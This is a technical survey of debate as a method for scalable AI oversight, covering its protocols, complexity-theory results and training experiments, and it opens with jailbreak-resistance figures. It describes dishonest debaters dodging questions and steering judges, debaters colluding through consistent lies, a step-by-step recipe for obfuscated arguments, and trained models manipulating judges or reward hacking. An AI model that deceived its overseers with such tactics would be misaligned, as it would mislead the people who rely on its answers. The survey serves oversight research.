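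The cheaper GPT-6 models made less progress. Bao Yilong (2026) reports the results from OpenAI's October system card in the Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of the hidden attacks (a 2.87% failure rate) and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80% (a 4.20% failure rate). If the test was the same as in August, Sol did slightly better than its predecessor and Luna did worse.

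## Debate as a zero-sum game

A program can confirm that an attacker has extracted a password. Debate is for questions where nobody has such a check and the judge couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one without help. In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, two models provide that help by competing to persuade the judge.

### The rules and the central claim

1. Both debaters see the question.
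2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater wins and the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement might have changed the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one debater can't change it again. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii partway through, she should have lost, because Bob had already given a better answer than Alaska. After training, users can take a model's answer without running the debate.

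The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose this gives an honest debater a 60% chance of beating a liar, while two honest debaters have equal chances. If Bob lies in a fifth of his debates, an honest Alice wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% of them. Bob wins the other 48%, but he could have won at least 50% by staying honest. Lying therefore can't be part of an equilibrium. Even a small advantage for honesty is enough for this argument, but whether honesty has any advantage depends on the question and the judge.

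Both debaters can defend the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. They still have to be opponents. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the two could collude by telling consistent lies.

### One path through a million claims

Suppose Alice claims that the design of a power station is safe. Her claim rests on 10 subclaims, each of those rests on 10 more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million simple claims, or leaves, such as the claim that a certain valve closes at a certain pressure. A judge who spent a minute checking each leaf would need about eight working years.

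In a debate, Alice lists her first 10 subclaims and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice lists the 10 claims that support it, and Bob picks again. After Bob's sixth choice they reach a leaf, which is the only subclaim the judge checks. By then the judge has seen 60 of the 1,111,110 subclaims.

If the design is unsafe, then at least one of the first 10 subclaims is false, or the 10 together don't prove Alice's claim, in which case Bob can object to that step. Otherwise, Bob picks a false subclaim, which must rest on another false one, and so on down to a false leaf. If the design is safe and Alice has argued honestly, every leaf is true, whichever subclaims Bob picks. With optimal play, checking one leaf is therefore enough to decide whether the design is safe.

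The leaf is good evidence only because an opponent chose it. If only one leaf were false, a random path would reach it one time in a million. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described one debater as having the tree in their head while the other looks for a flawed leaf.

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The debates were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The team therefore changed the rules so that each round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, and the last round decided the debate.

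### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

| What the judge has to go on | Questions it can settle | Complexity class |
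|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Those it can answer itself | P |
| Evidence from one adviser | Those where a right answer has evidence it can check | NP |
| A statement and one reply | Those where some statement survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow polynomially | Those a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

For a question q and statements x₁, x₂ and so on, Alice can win if

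∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice has a winning strategy if she can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a next statement, and so on until the judge says yes. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so debate with optimal play can settle all of them.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are really 6. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 7. At least one of them is therefore too high, and Bob picks it. They repeat this until one number is left:

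| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add up the counts and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each extra round doubles the range, so 60 rounds would cover about 10^18 numbers.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single adviser can also convince a judge of anything in PSPACE, if the judge can ask it a series of randomly chosen questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that such methods need a precise mathematical definition of the task. They can fail when correctness depends on human judgement, which one can consult but not write as a program. With two competing advisers, the judge can still check complex work in such cases.

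The judge may not have to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step he says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation Bob named, and 3 for its two inputs and its output.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results show that the judge's own ability need not limit the system.

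### The first experiment

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which was a network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one that it had to name in advance. The debaters had to show each pixel truthfully but could choose misleading ones.

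| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater counted as the winner only if it could beat all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

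The debaters in this experiment were search programs that could try out moves on the judge, so the results provide little evidence about whether models can learn to debate. The random pixels are also a weak baseline, because an honest adviser with no opponent could have chosen more informative ones. Some of the gain may therefore not come from competition.

### Consultancy

Later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model that the judge can't check may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

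"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (Michael et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people debated questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong, even though the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were no more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

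Judges might do better with debate than with consultancy because they hear both sides, or because the debaters rebut each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these explanations with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser sees the other's. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the difference comes from the rebuttals.

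Consultancy is still the usual baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read an exchange. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it about the same (51% before and 49% after).

### When the truth wins and when it doesn't

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse what debaters would do if they always made their best move. They divide the game into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. The debaters can work out how the argument would go for any pair of answers, and they choose their answers accordingly. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

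In their simplest model, the world is a list of facts, and a debater's only possible move is to reveal one of them. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact. If the judge ends with a belief b, and the debaters' answers were a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is

|b − a₁| subtracted from |b − a₂|

and the second debater's is the negative of that. A debater therefore wins by giving the answer closer to what the judge will end up believing, which may not be the truth.

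Suppose a claim is true only if four conditions all hold. Each independently has a 10% chance of holding, and all four do. If each debater can reveal four facts, either one can prove the claim alone, so both answer 100% and the debate error is zero. More generally, debate reaches the correct answer whenever each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact.

If each debater has three turns, a debater who correctly answers 100% loses. That debater can reveal only three of the conditions, and the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts, so the judge believes the claim has a 10% chance of being true. Both debaters can foresee this, so both answer 10%, although they know the claim is true. The debate error is 0.9, and it would be closer to 1 if the conditions were rarer.

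A debater can also stall. If it raises a problem that sounds serious, the opponent may have to spend several turns rebutting it. In other debates, each new fact reverses the judge's view, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks first. A large difference is a bad sign, but finding none is little evidence that the debate works, since the order makes no difference in the example with three turns.

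Debate is much better at reaching the truth in the power station example, where 60 subclaims can settle a question that depends on a million. This works because Alice can assert that all the subclaims are true, and Bob has to dispute one or concede. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters can't make such general claims, and the judge draws no conclusion from what the opponent leaves unchallenged. Kovařík and Carey consider general claims critical to the success of debate and suggest adding them.

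### Debaters who miss the best move

The original result requires debaters who can find their optimal moves. Suppose one leaf in the power station's tree is false, and Bob has a 90% chance of picking the right branch at each of the six levels. His chance of reaching the false leaf is 0.9^6, or 53%, so he misses Alice's lie almost half of the time. With a 99% chance at each level, he reaches it 94% of the time.

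Training both debaters to be equally strong doesn't ensure that the honest one wins, because building an argument with a hidden flaw can be easier than finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Later protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), change the rules to address it. Honest debaters may also need an infeasible amount of computation. For example, an honest debater counting the primes among numbers of up to 200 binary digits would need about 2^100 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

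Human debaters also miss good moves. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 46% of the judges' mistakes came after the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. This is somewhat encouraging, since better debaters should overlook less.

Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from the verdicts. The paper identifies problems that opposed debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts they will learn the most from, while opposed debaters are trying to win. So an opponent that would keep a fully trained debater honest can still hinder the training.

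### A judge who is wrong at the leaf

The result also requires the judge to be right about whichever leaf the debate reaches. Suppose the power station is safe, but the judge would wrongly reject one of the million leaves. Bob chooses the path, so he can lead the debate to that leaf and win. If the station is unsafe, Alice can also exploit the judge's errors by building an argument whose only false leaves are ones the judge will accept. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in a debate.

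Wrong verdicts during training can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k of the verdicts are wrong. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, its error rate can approach the rate of wrong feedback.

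Even a judge who understands the debate perfectly may not reward the right answer. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* gives the example of asking what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4, while Bob ignores the question and describes a practical way to make the world much safer. A judge who cares about consequences may pick Bob, to encourage more answers like his. One reader objected that the judge could use Bob's plan and still declare Alice the winner. According to the post, however, the verdict also trains the models, so a skilled debater could argue that rewarding the plan would do more good than following the rules. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would mostly avoid the problem, but would rule out many questions people want to ask.

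## Debate rules for debaters with limited computing power

The original debate game works if an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument with a flaw that nobody can find, including the dishonest debater. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Theorists have since proposed three sets of rules that avoid it, but each works for only some kinds of argument.

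### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with an argument that depends on 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he can work out the answer another way. But neither he nor Alice knows which step is false, so he can honestly say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are true.

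Bob can still insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument with 1,000 true steps. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be honest or to have one false step, then after checking ten steps and finding them all true, the judge should put the chance that it is honest at 1/(1 + 0.99), or 50.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps.

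Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number, and much cryptography relies on that being infeasible.

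Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why the factors are so hard to find. They were more worried by their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and the result would look like an honest one. The recipe is roughly this:

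1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if it were true.
3. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Repeat many times.

Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the original answer is easy to defend. The debater does not need to know which subclaims are false.

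Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too demanding.

They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This means the argument must be either fairly short or robust enough to be right unless many of its steps are wrong. This limit shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, where a right answer has a proof short enough to write out in full and check, possibly using random choices. The loss is serious because experts are often justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

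### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires Alice to write out her entire argument before Bob responds. The debaters and the judge all start with the question and a set of instructions for answering it. Some of the instructions may call for human judgement. The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and records every step. Where they call for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
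2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob here, because he can carry out the same instructions and compare the results. If the instructions take T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is a dominant strategy because the honest debater wins on every question against every opponent.

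This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another for cases where people's answers vary. In their example, the task is to review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

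If Bob doesn't object, a random draw decides whether the study counts as flawed, with a 75% chance that it does, and Alice continues from there. To keep either debater from controlling the draw, the protocol uses cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent that can't see the rest of the debate. With a language model, a developer can create this copy by deleting the earlier messages from its context. Each side asks the other's copy for a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the draw. The result is random as long as either number is. Barnes and Christiano had originally introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant.

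With random answers, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. But random answers also let small errors add up. Suppose a plan fails if any of 1,000 checks finds a problem, and none of them would. If Alice puts the chance of a problem at 0.1% for each check instead of zero, her estimates imply a 63% chance that the plan fails. The judge would find it very hard to detect a 0.1% error at any single step.

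The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the result can be to changes in the human answers. If the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result may change by at most K × δ, for some fairly small K. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers to check the disputed step precisely enough, so for a computation of a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000 for the debate to save any human effort. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers. A computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants, and the theorem is about how the required effort grows, but the protocol isn't practical as written.

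A more basic limit is that Alice has to write the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the protocol, points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge directly. Suppose it can solve a problem with 1,000 shortcuts, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain. The full argument has a million steps. Alice could cut this to 2,000 by listing the shortcuts and explaining only one, chosen by Bob. But if she gives a wrong result for one shortcut and neither debater knows which, Bob again has to guess which of the 1,000 to choose. The post suggests letting Bob test Alice on similar problems in which he has planted a solution, to see whether she can solve problems of that kind. This works in some cases but not others.

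### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to breaking claims into subclaims but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. Bob is a bit like a code reviewer who can't find the bug in a messy program but can still say that it probably has one and ask for tests before approving it.

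The players start with a yes-or-no question and a rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities for the subclaims. The rule turns these into a new estimate for the claim itself.
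4. Alice gains if the estimate has moved in the direction she predicted and loses if it has moved the other way, in proportion to the change.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance, but his estimates for the subclaims imply 60%. If Alice had said that 90% was too high, she gains 0.3 times the stakes at that level, which rise as the debate goes on. (The protocol bases rewards on random draws from Bob's estimates, which gives the same result on average.) Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. When Bob's estimates are accurate, she can expect to earn only this small reward for a correct answer.

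Suppose Alice gives 100 subclaims that all have to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low, then 99 times out of 100 she gains 0.01, and the other time she loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero. Saying that 99% is too high reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from obfuscation, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

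For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't tell from the truth on average. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely, and corrects his estimates whenever Alice's strategy detects an error. If there are few subclaims, the resulting Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But the corrections use the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to build one. Bob must also be able to use Alice's abilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover an Alice who can do things he can't.

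The number of subclaims matters because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false ones. In the example, it wasn't enough for him to give each of the 100 subclaims a 99% chance of being true, because if those chances were independent, all 100 would be true only 37% of the time. With q subclaims, the bound on the size of Bob's computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

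An honest Alice needs protection too, because a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. If 100 true subclaims all have to hold, Bob can deny the conclusion entirely while being only 1% off on each of them. The protocol therefore guarantees Alice a reward only for arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A Bob who lies about a stable argument has to make a noticeable error somewhere further down. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so what Alice gains there outweighs her earlier losses. (An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.)

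With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument gets an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers only a share s of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average score to s/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η. Being right more often therefore raises her score only slightly. With ρ = 4 and three levels, she averages about 0.0039 per debate if she is always right and about 0.0035 if she is right 90% of the time. The error η has to be smaller than this difference, and Bob's computation grows with 1/η².

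This gives a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. Bob's winning strategy depends on hers, so he can choose it only once hers is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this in training by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In equilibrium, Alice gives the right answer to nearly all questions, but this guarantee is an average over the training questions, so she could still be consistently wrong about a few rare ones.

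An honest Alice can lose if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't separate such arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. One suggestion is to have debaters write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

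### Rejecting fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and he no longer estimates probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims, and says whether each of them is true. By the agreed rule, these answers have to lead to her answer to the question.
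2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After a set number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

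In one example, an AI system has written a social science paper that relies on a certain statistical assumption. The assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, a majority is 50. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them, or 66, support the assumption. If there is actually no majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of finding one by checking a single paper at random. But if she says that 50 papers support it, she may be lying about only one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

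| Papers that Alice says agree | Fewest lies if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 of 99 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it works for any rule, not just majorities. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. With 66 papers in favour, reversing any 17 overturns the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 in favour, reversing any one is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

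Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so the subclaims she answered falsely have a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, the agreed limit, so Bob picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He has to understand the structure of the argument, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

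At every level, a debate about a false claim has at least a 1/4 chance of moving to a false subclaim if the sensitivity is 4. With three levels and 99 subclaims for each claim, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, and each debate has at least a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance of ending on a false one. Running 64 debates would catch a lie about 63% of the time, and running 191 would catch it 95% of the time. The method needs so few debates only because the argument is robust. In the power station example, every claim needed all 10 of its subclaims, so the sensitivity was 10 at each of six levels, and Bob's method would do no better than picking a bottom-level claim at random.

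An honest Alice who has a suitable argument wins every time, whatever Bob does. If she gives a false answer, Bob's method catches her with at least the stated probability, whatever she does, and enough repetitions make this nearly certain. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both players. The term is slightly too strong for Bob's strategy, because in a single debate, a Bob who happened to know where the lie was would do better to go straight to it than to pick at random. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate gives one only on average. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would, but report no training experiments.

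The new protocol is no better at handling honest but fragile arguments. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers to support her claim, so she can't use this argument for a true claim that only 60 support. She also has to know the right answer to every subclaim she puts forward. Bob's calculation is easy for a majority rule, where every supporting paper counts the same, but a less regular rule may require him to consider up to 2^q sets of subclaims.

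### What a black box costs

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better with these arguments, unless it makes further assumptions about human judgement. They imagine an honest Bob and the judge working together as a single checker. The checker sees the entire tree of subclaims and can look up what a person would say about any claim at the bottom. Suppose that the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, and that the claims at the bottom are all different. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the answers turn out to be, the checker needs at least

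(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

lookups. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95% reliability, that is 58. If Alice relied on majorities of 50 out of 99 at every level, it would be 112,500.

The proof shows that a liar can always put false answers where the checker is unlikely to look. There are many sets of bottom claims whose answers, if changed, would overturn the conclusion. For at least one of these sets, a checker with m lookups has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at any claim in it. If the answers in that set changed, the checker would usually see the same answers as before and give the same verdict, even though the correct conclusion had changed.

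These lookups include the ones Bob makes by predicting what people would say, so the bound is on the total work of finding a flaw, not on people's time. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human judgement, but the debaters would have to go through the whole tree.

The bound treats human judgement as a black box, which one can question without seeing how it reaches its answers, and according to Li and colleagues, so does all earlier theory of debate. Any protocol that handles more fragile arguments will therefore need either some extra knowledge of how the judge works or a different way of breaking up problems. Shamir's theorem about a single adviser is a precedent for using extra knowledge, since it relies on having the exact definition of the computation. The equivalent for human judgement would be something like reading the code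 behind a person's opinions. Li and colleagues consider that implausible but leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explore two such assumptions that remove the need for a second debater. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. A single adviser can't convince an efficient judge of every computation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. However, some computations give the same result even when a small share ε of the answers is wrong. The judge can then spot-check on the order of 1/ε answers, or 100 if the result stays the same with 1% of the answers wrong. This robustness is closely related to low sensitivity. Chen and colleagues think it is a natural condition for human judgement, which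 is error-prone, and suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Their other assumption is that the box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula. A single lookup is then enough even when the result is fragile, at least against an adviser with limited computing power. One can convert any database into this form, but human judgement may not have a comparable structure. Chen and colleagues' protocols also need a full description of the computation in advance, while in Li and colleagues' debates Alice can work out her subclaims as she goes.

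### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, counting both the debaters' messages and the input to the problem. The messages can be any length.

If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. Every input bit must be among those positions, since otherwise changing it could never change the verdict. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20. A judge who can choose bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

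Surprisingly, for every problem that debate can settle with messages of polynomial length, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve this by having Alice write out, after the debate, the steps the judge would take to reach a verdict. The judge then checks only the step that Bob disputes.

The paper gives a practical figure of around 20 lookups for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but this is really the minimum. Its upper bound for a circuit is log₂ of the number of logical operations, plus 3, so a circuit with a trillion operations could take 43 lookups. That is still very few, although looking up a bit and applying a logical rule is much quicker than deciding whether a study has a serious flaw.

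These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the case of limited debaters open. If the debaters can carry out the whole computation, Bob can repeat Alice's steps until he finds the wrong one. For a problem too large for that, a few dozen bits would still settle the dispute, but Bob might have no practical way to find them.

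## Training models by debate

The theory of debate describes when an honest debater can win, but training rewards a model for winning by any means the judge accepts. In experiments so far, models have learned both to find better answers and real flaws and to manipulate the judge.

### Debates with assigned sides

Researchers at Anthropic trained models to debate in 2023, but the training didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. A year later, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that their training did. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One copy of the model argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each copy wrote two speeches that quoted the story, and the judge, a version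 of GPT-4 Turbo, estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

At each turn, the training program sampled two speeches for one side, played both versions of the debate to the end, and scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in that side. The model learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech. After training, it won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although training did not reward the debaters for making the judge accurate.

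Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The consultants seem to have learned some quirks of their particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues also tried a judge that had not been used in training, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story as before.

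Rebuttals contributed little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge a case for each side. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, which left no room for rebuttals.

Because the experimenters assigned the sides, these results don't show whether debate improves the answers that a model chooses for itself.

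### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with problems like those in a difficult high-school mathematics competition. One debate runs as follows:

1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
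3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. If a share r of the votes goes to the generator, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, that is 0.75 and 0.25.

The generator and critic are a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model given different instructions. They share all their weights, so training one role may interfere with the other. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves about 66% of the problems. The larger model starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge, much as future models might overtake the people or older models that supervise them.

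Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained the generator with the same judge but no critic, and with a program that checked the generator's answers.

As in the original proposal, users would get only the generator's first solution. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator learns to give correct solutions.

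### How much accuracy debate recovered

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside training |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Verified answers give a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. Using one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

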